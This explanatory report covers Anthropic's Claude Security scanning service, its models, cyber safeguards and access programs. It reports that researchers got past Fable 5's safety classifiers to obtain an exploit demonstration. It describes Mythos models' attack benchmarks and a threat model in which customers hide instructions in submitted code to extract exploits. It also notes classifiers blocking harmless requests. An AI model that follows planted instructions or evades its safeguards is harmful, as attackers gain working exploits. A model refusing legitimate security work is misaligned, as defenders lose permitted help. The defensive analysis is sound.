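# Claude Security: Anthropic's code-scanning service and its 2026 public beta

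## What Anthropic released on April 30, 2026

Claude Security is an Anthropic service that scans an organization's source code, reports suspected security flaws and proposes fixes for people to approve. Anthropic first offered it on February 20, 2026, as a limited preview called Claude Code Security. On April 30, the company renamed it and opened it as a public beta to every organization with a Claude Enterprise subscription. Anthropic has since moved the scans to a stronger model, replaced on-request scans with continuous ones and shut down the April version, so the launch coverage is partly out of date.

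### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do harm. For example, an online shop's program might copy the text from its search box straight into a database command. A visitor could then type database language instead of a product name and retrieve other customers' addresses. The careless copying is the vulnerability, which programmers call SQL injection, after the language of the commands. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, here the text that retrieves the addresses. A patch is a code change that removes the vulnerability, for instance by making the database treat everything from the search box as plain text.

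Official definitions of "vulnerability" cover more than code. The definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of vulnerability reports, notes that vulnerabilities can arise as early as a system's design and as late as its deployment. A scanner that works from source code can examine only some of these weaknesses. For example, the code may not show that an administrator has left a database open to the internet.

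A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about, so they have had no days to fix it. Zero-days often appear in accounts of what AI models can find because they aren't on any list of known flaws. In February, for example, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 zero-days in open-source code.

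A finding is a suspected vulnerability that a scan reports, and a false positive is a finding that turns out not to be a real vulnerability. In the shop, a scanner might flag the search box although another part of the program has already cleaned the visitor's text. Someone has to read the code to find that out, so a tool with many false positives wastes its users' time. A scan can also miss real vulnerabilities. Recall is the share of all real vulnerabilities in the code that a scan finds. A scanner that flagged every line would have perfect recall, but it would be useless because its users would still have to check every line.

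### What rule-based static analysis catches and misses

Static analysis is automated checking of source code without running it, usually by matching rules or known patterns. The simplest form searches for risky text. Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* describes an add-on for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that includes this kind of search as one layer. Whenever Claude Code edits a file, the add-on searches the new text for strings such as `eval(`, which runs a piece of text as program code, or `pickle`, a Python module that can run hidden code when it loads a stored object. Because the search uses no AI model, it adds no usage cost and gives the same result every time.

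Rules work well on flaws that look alike wherever they occur. *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), the Anthropic post that introduced the preview, gives exposed passwords and outdated encryption as examples. It lists flaws in business logic and broken access control among those that rules often miss. For example, access control is broken if the shop displays invoice 1041 to anyone who asks for it. Every line of the program may be ordinary, but the program never checks whether the visitor owns the invoice. A rule has no suspicious text to match, and the code may not state anywhere that invoices are private.

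Plain text matching is an old form of static analysis, however. *Memoir* (2026), a paper on reducing false positives, traces the development of these tools. Early ones such as FlawFinder and RATS matched patterns, and FindBugs later added data-flow analysis for Java. Current products such as CodeQL and Semgrep combine analysis across functions with taint tracking, which follows untrusted input through a program to the place where it could do damage. Anthropic lists data-flow tracing among the things that set Claude apart from rule-based tools. This overstates the difference, because good static analyzers trace data flows too, though they still need someone to have written a rule for the kind of flaw in question.

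*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026), a study of how analyzers perform over a decade of changes to C and C++ programs, collects earlier measurements of how many vulnerabilities analyzers miss. Li and colleagues found that seven Java tools together missed 70.9% of real-world vulnerabilities. Lipp and colleagues found that C analyzers missed 47% to 80% of 192 real vulnerabilities. Bennett and colleagues found that individual tools detected 11.2% to 26.5% of vulnerabilities, before they extended the rules of one of the tools, Semgrep.

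Better rules can help a scanner find many more vulnerabilities. In *SAGA* (2026), existing Python scanners in their standard configuration found at most about 60% of 108 known vulnerabilities. The paper's own static analyzer, with a library of purpose-written definitions, found all 108 and raised one false positive. But these vulnerabilities were already known, and *SAGA* acknowledges that a developer cannot anticipate which ones will turn up. Extra rules can also produce more false positives. Studies cited in *Memoir* found that false-positive rates on real projects frequently exceed 50%.

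This work shows that rule-based tools miss many vulnerabilities, but none of it tested Claude Security, and measuring how many of them an AI model finds would take separate evidence. In its documentation for a plugin that uses the same technology, Anthropic recommends running the scanner alongside static analysis tools, because their fixed checks complement a model whose results vary between runs.

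### From the February preview to the April beta

The preview was a feature of the web version of Claude Code. Enterprise and Team customers could apply to join, and Anthropic offered open-source maintainers free and faster access. Johnson reported for the news site CyberScoop that testers had to agree to scan only code that their company owned and had the rights to scan, which ruled out third-party code and other people's open-source projects.

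Most of the product's main parts already existed in February. The model re-examined each finding before a person saw it and attached severity and confidence ratings. Findings appeared on a dashboard with suggested patches, and no patch went into the code until a developer approved it.

Anthropic opened Claude Security to all Enterprise customers on April 30, according to its announcement, *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026). Once an administrator switches it on, users can open it from the Claude.ai sidebar, select a code repository and start a scan. This took a single click in the demonstration video described in ITPro's *Anthropic targets vulnerability detection gains with Claude Security public beta*. Customers do not have to write software that connects to Anthropic's models or build an agent. Each finding includes an explanation, the likely impact, a way to reproduce the problem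 and instructions for a patch, which the user can open and work through in Claude Code.

The scans ran on Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model. The company had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but reserved it for the organizations selected for its Project Glasswing. CRN's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security* pointed out that the new service did not use Mythos Preview.

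Compared with the preview, the beta added:

- scheduled scans, so that a team can have its code checked at regular intervals without starting each scan by hand;
- scans of a single directory within a repository;
- dismissals with reasons, which let a later reviewer see why a colleague set a finding aside;
- export of findings as CSV, a table format that spreadsheets can open, or as Markdown, a simple format for text documents;
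- webhooks, which are automatic messages from one program to another, for sending results to tools such as the chat service Slack or the task tracker Jira.

All of these help a security team fit the scanner into its routine without changing how it looks for vulnerabilities. Anthropic had already described a confidence rating in February, although ITPro presented the rating as another result of the testers' feedback.

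Anthropic connected the release with three lessons from the preview, which hundreds of organizations had used. First, teams told the company that findings they could trust sped up their work, so detection quality mattered most. Second, early users repeatedly cited the time between a scan and a fix. Several teams went from scan to applied patch in one sitting, a process that would otherwise have taken days of back-and-forth between security staff and engineers. Third, customers wanted continuing coverage instead of single audits, which Anthropic gave as its reason for adding schedules.

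These are Anthropic's own conclusions about its customers, and it published no figures to support them. The announcement gives no count of vulnerabilities found, no false-positive rate and no exact number where it uses the word "several". It includes five statements from customers. Suha Can, the chief security officer of the delivery company DoorDash, wrote that the scanner "surfaces deep vulnerabilities accurately". Krzysztof Katowicz-Kowalewski, a security engineer at the data company Snowflake, reported "novel, high-quality findings" from early testing. Matt Aromatorio, a head of security, said that patches built with the tool had closed real vulnerabilities in minutes. Anthropic selected all five statements and was unlikely to include a negative one. They are reasonable evidence that some experienced teams found the preview useful, but they don't show how typical those teams were.

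The press reports of the launch add little to this. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic announces Claude Security public beta to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026) repeated Anthropic's statement that users had fixed flaws which existing tools had missed for years. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Security to Counter AI-Powered Exploit Surge* (2026) went further than Anthropic. It explained the demand for high confidence as a demand for "no more false positives" and said the product's confidence rating met it. A confidence rating estimates how likely a finding is to be real, which helps a reader decide what to look at first but doesn't remove false positives from the list.

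### The later versions and who can use them

Anthropic then rebuilt the service within seven months. In August, it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that scans now ran on a model from the restricted Mythos line. The larger change came on October 21, according to Cornelißen's *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026). The new version scans a codebase once as a baseline and then scans changes without anyone scheduling them (Pogorelec, *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code*, 2026). Anthropic retired the older version a month later, according to its help page, *Use Claude Security*.

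| Date in 2026 | Step | Effect for customers |
|---|---|---|
| August 21 | Scans on Claude Mythos 5 | Enterprise customers get the results of a restricted model without direct access to it |
| October 21 | Continuous scanning | A deep first scan, then scans of changes; automatic tracking of fixes; an editable threat model, which is a written account of how a system is deployed, who can reach it and which risks its owner accepts |
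| November 23 | Retirement of the earlier version | The old version runs no scans, and customers cannot open it or export from it; Anthropic copied the findings of most projects to the new one |

In the rebuilt service, customers can still restrict a scan to one folder and dismiss a finding with a reason, now as a false positive, an accepted risk, a duplicate or something else. The fixed schedules offered in April are gone because the service now times scans according to the risk and complexity of the changes. For exporting findings, Anthropic now lists webhooks, an API and a connector that makes findings available inside Claude. It no longer lists CSV or Markdown files.

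Customers also lost some of their records in the move. Dismissed findings kept their status and notes, but Anthropic did not copy the name of the person who dismissed them, the date a scan first found them, the scan history or the links to proposed fixes. In April the company had promoted documented dismissals as something future reviewers could trust. A team that relied on them for an audit still has the reasons but will need its own records to show who gave them and when.

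By Anthropic's count, use has since grown. Cornelißen relayed the company's figures of thousands of organizations and more than a million vulnerabilities found since April, but cautioned that nobody independent had checked them. The figures also don't show how many of those vulnerabilities a person had confirmed as real.

Eligibility has barely changed since the announcement. In April Anthropic promised that access was "coming soon" for customers on Team and on Max, a plan for individuals. This was a step back for Team customers, who could apply for access in February. According to an editor's note at the top of Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, the Max plan of that time covers what are now two plans, Max and Ultra, so the promise applies to both. As of December 6, the help page still lists only Enterprise and still describes the service as a beta. Each Enterprise user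 also needs a seat that includes Claude Code. Where a company assigns custom roles, an administrator has to grant access to Claude Security separately, because the setting for all generally available features excludes beta products.

### The plugin and the older review command

Customers outside the Enterprise plan can use the Claude Security plugin, a separate scanner based on the same technology as Claude Security. Anthropic released it in the week of July 20, according to the company's *Week 30 · July 20–24, 2026* (2026). The plugin runs inside the user's Claude Code session, on any paid plan or through another company's cloud, and writes its report to a folder on the user's computer. Anthropic intends it for people who want to avoid its hosted infrastructure or who need Anthropic to retain none of their data.

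The plugin differs from the hosted service in two ways that affect what it finds. First, it uses whichever models the user's account offers. According to Anthropic's current product page, *Claude Security*, scans on Mythos models are available only in the hosted service. Second, the plugin does not monitor a repository by default, so someone starts a scan and leaves Claude Code open until it ends.

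A team can automate it, though, with a job for GitHub Actions, which runs tasks automatically when code changes on the code-hosting site GitHub. The job scans a pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) and can block it from entering the main code. In *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*, Smith (2026) presented such checks on December 2 as an integration of Claude Security. But Anthropic's documentation describes the job as part of the plugin, so a company does not need the Enterprise plan to run it. The company does need access to Anthropic's programming interface or another provider of the models, because the job cannot sign in with an ordinary paid plan.

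Claude Code's `/security-review` command is older and simpler than the plugin or the hosted service. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* (2025) introduced it on August 6, 2025, more than six months before the preview. A developer types the command for a quick check before submitting code, and Claude makes a single pass over the changes on the current branch. It looks for common problems such as SQL injection, faulty login checks and known flaws in outside packages, according to Anthropic's *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code*. The plugin and the hosted service can search a whole codebase, including old code, and they put each finding through a separate review before reporting it.

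The terms of Claude Security still forbid customers to scan others' code, except for open-source components in their own codebase. Open-source projects can also opt in to OSS Scanner, a free service that scans them periodically, which Anthropic launched on October 8 (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026).

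## Which Claude model runs the scans, and who may use it

As of December 2026, a model from Anthropic's restricted Mythos line runs Claude Security's scans. Customers receive the model's findings but cannot prompt it. The April version used the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 because Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, about three weeks before the public beta of Claude Security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own tests of the model. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to attack software. Its ability to do so came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent work, which also made it better at patching flaws.

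Mythos Preview most clearly outperformed Opus 4.6, then the company's next-best model, at turning known flaws into exploits. One test used vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, which runs programs embedded in web pages. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it produced a working exploit 181 times and partly succeeded in 29 more cases.

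A second test covered about a thousand open-source projects. The models tried to crash the programs from roughly 7,000 entry points, and Anthropic graded the worst crash on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to an attacker's full control over what the program does next (tier 5). Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten separate, fully patched targets.

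Anthropic ran these tests on its own model, and outsiders could not check many of its wider claims. Carlini and colleagues reported thousands more serious vulnerabilities but withheld most details because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found so far. For some of the vulnerabilities, they published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, readers can use the hash to confirm that the company already had it in April.

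*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports two kinds of outside test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

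The early version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested did not finish its other simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. A newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's May update, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Anthropic gave this newer version to outside organizations in April, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

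The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders, and the model started with network access and was not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests also don't measure how well a model finds flaws by reading source code, which is what a model does in Claude Security.

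### Whether Mythos is better at finding flaws

Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on computer security, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. He said the press had repeated Anthropic's claims until this belief became common wisdom. He also found it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of the reported flaws, and he objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release details.

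Epoch AI collected evidence that supports Schneier, whose post does not compare Mythos with any other model. The security startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognize several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. Recognizing a published flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase, so this only partly supports him.

Curl, a widely used data-transfer library, provides stronger evidence. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on the code. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false positives. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems to a "more advanced degree" than earlier tools had. Opus 4.6 had also done well before Mythos Preview appeared. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic sent Firefox 112 bugs found with the model, all of them real.

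The best reply distinguishes finding a vulnerability from building an exploit for it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly test exploit building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). On this evidence, Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting vulnerabilities.

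The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. In April, the number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code still hard enough to separate the best models.

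Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. It expected Mythos Preview's practical advantage to come from fewer false positives and better judgments of severity. A model that can build an exploit can use it to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Curl's maintainers remarked that the model raised few false positives, although it raised four in their own code.

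Schneier's flat denial is therefore stronger than the public evidence supports, although he is right that Anthropic had not published enough to prove the opposite. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that moving Claude Security's scans from an Opus model to a Mythos model may have made customers' lists of findings more accurate but not much longer.

### Project Glasswing and the decision to restrict Mythos Preview

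Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations through Project Glasswing and had no plans to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. Three are the large cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, and two are the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The others are the bank JPMorganChase, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Members could use the model to scan their own systems and open-source software, and for other defensive work such as penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission.

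The purpose was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities before long, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) estimated that many would do so within 6 to 12 months. It also announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including organizations in power, water and healthcare. For most members, it estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

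These criteria excluded most companies that write software. A regional insurer might have millions of lines of code and valuable customer records, but a flaw in its claims system would not endanger 100 million people. In April, Anthropic presented Claude Security as its way to reach this "much wider set of organizations", so the scanner needed a model that Anthropic was willing to release to everyone.

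### The safeguards on Opus 4.7

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it said it would first try new cyber safeguards on a less dangerous model. That model was Opus 4.7, released the following week. Anthropic said Opus 4.7 had weaker cyber abilities than Mythos Preview, and that it had experimented during training with ways to reduce those abilities in particular. The release announcement gives no measure of how well this worked.

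Anthropic also added automatic checks that block requests suggesting prohibited or high-risk cyber use. A July version of its help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, describes both categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, are almost always malicious. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability, also have legitimate purposes like testing a defense. The checks block both by default, but a security team can ask Anthropic to unblock the dual uses for its own work.

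These safeguards allowed vulnerability scanning because looking for flaws in one's own code falls outside both categories. In October, Anthropic still listed it among the tasks that all users could do with its generally available models, so a Claude Security customer needs no special permission to run a scan. But if the customer's security team doubts a finding and asks Claude to check it by attacking a test copy of the application, the safeguards may block the request, because Anthropic lists validating exploits among the jobs that can require approval.

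### The Cyber Verification Program

Security teams get this approval through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic launched with Opus 4.7. At first, the program had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's generally available lines. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic divided it into three tiers and included Mythos models in all of them. The table is based on Anthropic's current help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

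| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Applicants | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
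| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Applicants prove their identity and describe their security work, and organizations also state that they have security controls such as multi-factor authentication. Red teams, which simulate attacks on an organization, must supply further evidence, such as professional certifications or an accreditation. Some activities, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and the mass destruction of data, are prohibited at every tier. By default, members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

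An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons an organization can be refused even if its intentions are honest. Anthropic considers the organization's legal environment and whether someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It reviews applicants for Specialized Access with the US government. Project Glasswing's members move into that tier without new approval for current models.

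The October change made direct access to Mythos much easier to get than it was in April. An independent researcher with a paid plan can now apply for Defense Access, which allows them to prompt a Mythos model directly but does not cover exploit development. The target response time is two days. Claude Security customers do not need to apply, but they do not control the model that scans their code.

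### The June dispute with the US government

Between these changes, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released on June 9. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would be less likely to miss a dangerous one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they also blocked ambiguous requests, such as requests to find security vulnerabilities. This would have made Fable 5 a poor choice for running a scanner.

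Researchers at Amazon found a way around the classifiers and got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on June 12 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

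Anthropic complied with the directive but disagreed with it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the bypass was narrow, that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading AI companies. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law. In later tests, Anthropic found that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

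The government explained much less in public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also said that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). He didn't explain in either remark what officials thought an attacker could do with the bypass. Anthropic's argument that the bypass revealed nothing unusual is specific and plausible, but it rests mainly on the company's own tests.

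On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to both models on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

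Claude Security almost certainly kept running during the shutdown. Ten days before the order, Anthropic described it as using public models such as Claude Opus 4.8, and on June 12 the company said access to all models except Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would continue. Mythos 5 did not begin running scans until late August. Anthropic did not mention Claude Security in its two posts about the shutdown, so this is an inference from the dates and models involved.

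A similar order today would probably interrupt the scans, at least until Anthropic moved them to another model. It is less clear whether an order against foreign access to a model would also apply to foreign customers who receive only its findings. The June order came before Claude Security worked that way.

### Mythos 5 behind the scan

On August 21, Anthropic moved Claude Security's scans to Mythos 5 without giving customers direct access to it. Anthropic described a process that works as follows:

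1. An administrator enables Claude Security, and a user selects a repository.
2. Mythos 5 scans the code. The user has no prompt box in which to give it a different task.
3. The service returns findings, each with a category from a standard list of software weaknesses, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix.
4. The user opens a finding in Claude Code to work on the fix. Claude Code uses the models that the organization already has, so the scan does not give anyone Mythos for other work.
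5. A person reviews the patch and decides whether to approve it.

For example, a Mythos 5 scan could find that the regional insurer's claims system shows one customer's documents to another. The insurer's developers would then write and test the fix with an Opus model. If they asked that model for a working exploit, the usual safeguards would apply.

Mythos 5 was a modest improvement on Mythos Preview but a large one on Opus 4.8. On CyScenarioBench, a test in which models must complete a full simulated attack, Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. The scores measure attacks, so customers cannot use them to work out how many more flaws a scan finds.

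Anthropic does not currently state which version runs the scans, and its help page refers only to "a Claude Mythos model". Anthropic has released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 since August, and both are open to members of the Cyber Verification Program, but that does not mean Claude Security uses either one. Some parts of the service use other models for simpler jobs, such as listing the files in a directory. Customers choose the model for each project's chat from those their organization allows.

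The missing version number matters to a team that compares scans over time. If a December scan reports a flaw that a September scan missed, the cause may be a newer model or chance, because two scans of the same code can give different results. The fields that Anthropic lists for a finding include the commit (the exact version of the code scanned) but not the model.

### How much safer output-only access is

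Anthropic chose this arrangement because it considers direct access the riskiest kind. A malicious user who can prompt a model can try to steer it toward harmful work. Anthropic argues that the risk is "much lower" if users can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or a security alert.

This argument is strong for exploits. Building one usually takes repeated attempts, and in Anthropic's tests the model ran the target program and revised its hypotheses as it went. A Claude Security customer cannot ask for an exploit, request a better one when the first fails, or direct the model at somebody's live website. Customers therefore cannot use the ability in which Mythos most clearly outperforms other models.

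It offers less protection against someone who wants to discover flaws, because a finding contains much more than an alert. According to Anthropic, a field called "How the attack works" explains how an attacker would reach and exploit the problem. The finding also gives the preconditions, likely impact, relevant files and line numbers, and can include a diagram of the attack path. The code's owner needs this information to decide whether the flaw is real and how urgently to fix it, but it would be just as useful to someone planning an attack on the same software.

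An attacker would still have to turn the finding into an exploit, but another model or a skilled person could do that. Exploit benchmarks test a similar step by giving a model a description of a known vulnerability and asking it to build the exploit. Most models are much worse at this than Mythos, but Anthropic expects many other companies to have similar models soon, some perhaps without safeguards. Output-only access will provide less protection as those models spread.

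Customers also partly control what the scanning model reads, because they choose the code, can edit the project's threat model and can add documents about their systems. A malicious customer could hide instructions in any of these, asking the model to include a working exploit in its explanation of a finding. The fixed format makes this harder than ordinary prompting, but several of its fields contain free text. Anthropic says it and its partners use measures against abuse to keep the model within its task in partners' products. Its August announcement includes no tests of those measures or of Claude Security's resistance to hidden instructions.

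Anthropic applies the same distinction to other companies' products. Members of the Cyber Verification Program can now apply to offer defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model. In October, it had not yet opened applications for either kind.

The arrangement is probably much safer than giving every Enterprise customer an unrestricted Mythos model, although Anthropic has not published a measurement of the difference. Its main weakness is that an attacker can get a detailed list of flaws in any code they manage to scan, so it matters whose code customers are allowed to submit.

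### The rule that customers scan only their own code

Customers may not scan other people's code, except for open-source components in their own codebase. This ban matters most for code that people can read but do not own. An attacker cannot scan a bank's source code without obtaining it, but anyone can download an open-source project, a contractor may keep a former client's code, and criminals sometimes steal code from companies. In these cases the rule makes the limit clear to honest customers and gives Anthropic a reason to close an account. It will not deter someone who already intends to commit a crime unless Anthropic can detect the violation.

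The exception for open-source components is also broad. Many companies that handle video include FFmpeg, an open-source video-processing library. The exception lets such a company scan its copy, and it could discover a zero-day that affects everyone else who uses the library. The company needs this exception because a flaw in a component can expose its own product. But the scope-of-use rule does not require it to tell FFmpeg's maintainers what it found.

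Anthropic's published setup steps confirm that a customer can access the code, but not that the customer owns it. For code on GitHub, an owner of the customer's Claude organization installs Anthropic's GitHub app and grants it access to selected repositories. For code hosted elsewhere, the customer enters the repository's address and an access token, a kind of password that lets the service read the code. Neither method prevents someone from copying another organization's project into their own repository and connecting that.

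Anthropic could compare submitted code with public projects, but simple matching would flag nearly every customer because most company software contains open-source components. A better check might look for repositories that consist almost entirely of someone else's project. But many companies legitimately keep complete copies of components they depend on, so a person would have to review the suspicious cases. Stolen private code would be even harder to recognize because Anthropic would usually have no original to compare it with.

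Enforcement after a scan is more realistic. Claude Security does not offer zero data retention, under which Anthropic would keep none of a customer's data, and Anthropic reserves the right to retain data to address violations of its usage policy. If a software maker suspected that a Claude Security customer had scanned its code, Anthropic might therefore be able to investigate and close the customer's account.

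The Enterprise requirement may also discourage anonymous misuse. But Anthropic checks the identity of even individual applicants for Defense Access, while the setup requirements for Claude Security include no identity check beyond any done when a company buys the Enterprise plan.

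## How a scan reads a codebase

In the current version of Claude Security, a team sets up a project once, and Claude keeps scanning its code until someone pauses it. Anthropic explains how customers operate the service but publishes little about what the model does during a scan. Its documentation for the plugin is more detailed.

### Setting up a project

A project is a group of up to eight repositories that Claude examines together. The user selects a branch and a scope for each one. According to Anthropic's help page, Claude scans the repositories that are in scope and reports findings only in those. Others can be included as context, which Claude reads during scans. Both kinds count toward the limit of eight.

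The online shop, for instance, might keep its website and billing service in separate repositories and use a login library that another team maintains. The shop's security team could put the website and billing service in scope and add the library for context. Claude could then check how the library identifies a customer, and the security team would not receive findings that only the other team can fix.

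Claude traces data across the repositories in a project, and Pogorelec reports that this lets it detect problems that span several services. A company with 40 small services would need at least five projects and would have to decide which services to group together. If the website and the billing service ended up in different projects, Claude could miss a flaw that depends on both.

Some companies keep many products in one huge repository. Anthropic advises them to scan only the folders that need coverage. Claude can still read the rest of the repository for context.

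Claude reads the code and drafts a threat model, which the team can edit. The team can also add documents about the system's architecture, the security policies that apply to it and anything else a new security engineer would need to know. In later scans, Claude uses the threat model to decide what to report and how to rate each finding.

These additions supply facts that the code may not show, such as whether the shop's administration page is open to the whole internet or only to computers in the office. In *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code*, a talk based on work at Anthropic, Yan (2026) also argued that a security agent needs context about the system as well as its source code.

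### The baseline scan and the scans that follow

The baseline scan covers everything in scope and takes several minutes to several hours, depending on repository size. Users can close the page while it runs, and Claude Security can email them when it finishes with new findings.

After that, Claude regularly checks for new commits. It decides how much to scan based on the risk and complexity of the changes and the project's effort setting. A spelling fix on the shop's help page would presumably get less attention than a new way of verifying payments. Anthropic does not publish the criteria, so a customer cannot predict exactly what will trigger a scan.

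A follow-up scan can be incremental, covering only certain changes, or it can cover the whole project again, depending partly on how much time has passed. The Activity tab shows which kind of scan Claude ran and which changes it covered.

Classmethod's *I tried doing vulnerability scanning, detection, and remediation all in one go* (2026) documents the earlier version step by step. The tester wrote a deliberately vulnerable practice application, a single file of a few hundred lines, and the scan finished within five minutes. The main differences from the current version are these:

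| | April version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Code in one scan | One repository, or part of it | Up to eight repositories, each with its own scope |
| Where the code can be hosted | GitHub | GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket, Azure DevOps and other Git servers |
| What starts a scan | A user or a schedule | Project setup, then new commits |
| Depth | The user chooses Standard or Extended effort | Claude chooses a full or incremental scan, taking the effort setting into account |

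Anthropic made the change because teams wanted up-to-date coverage without having to schedule it. The new arrangement should catch a dangerous code change sooner than a monthly scan would, but it is less predictable. A company that wants a full scan just before each release can no longer schedule one, and has to check the Activity tab to see whether a recent scan was full.

### Tracing an invoice through three files

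Tracing data flow means following a piece of data from the point where it enters a program, through every function that handles it, to the point where the program uses it. Suppose that the shop's program shows customers their invoices with the following code, which is spread over three files:

```
File 1: routes
    when someone requests /invoices/{id}:
        require_login()
        return show_invoice(id)

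File 2: billing
    function show_invoice(id):
        invoice = load_invoice(id)
        return make_page(invoice)

File 3: database
    function load_invoice(id):
        return query("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", id)
```

Each file looks reasonable on its own. The first makes the visitor log in, the second turns an invoice into a web page, and the third fetches the invoice from the database. The question mark in the third file's command makes the database treat the invoice number as plain data, which prevents SQL injection.

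A customer who has received invoice 1041 can log in, change the number in the browser's address bar to 1042 and read another customer's invoice. The program checks that the visitor is a customer but not that the invoice belongs to them, which exposes every customer's invoices. Security engineers call this an insecure direct object reference.

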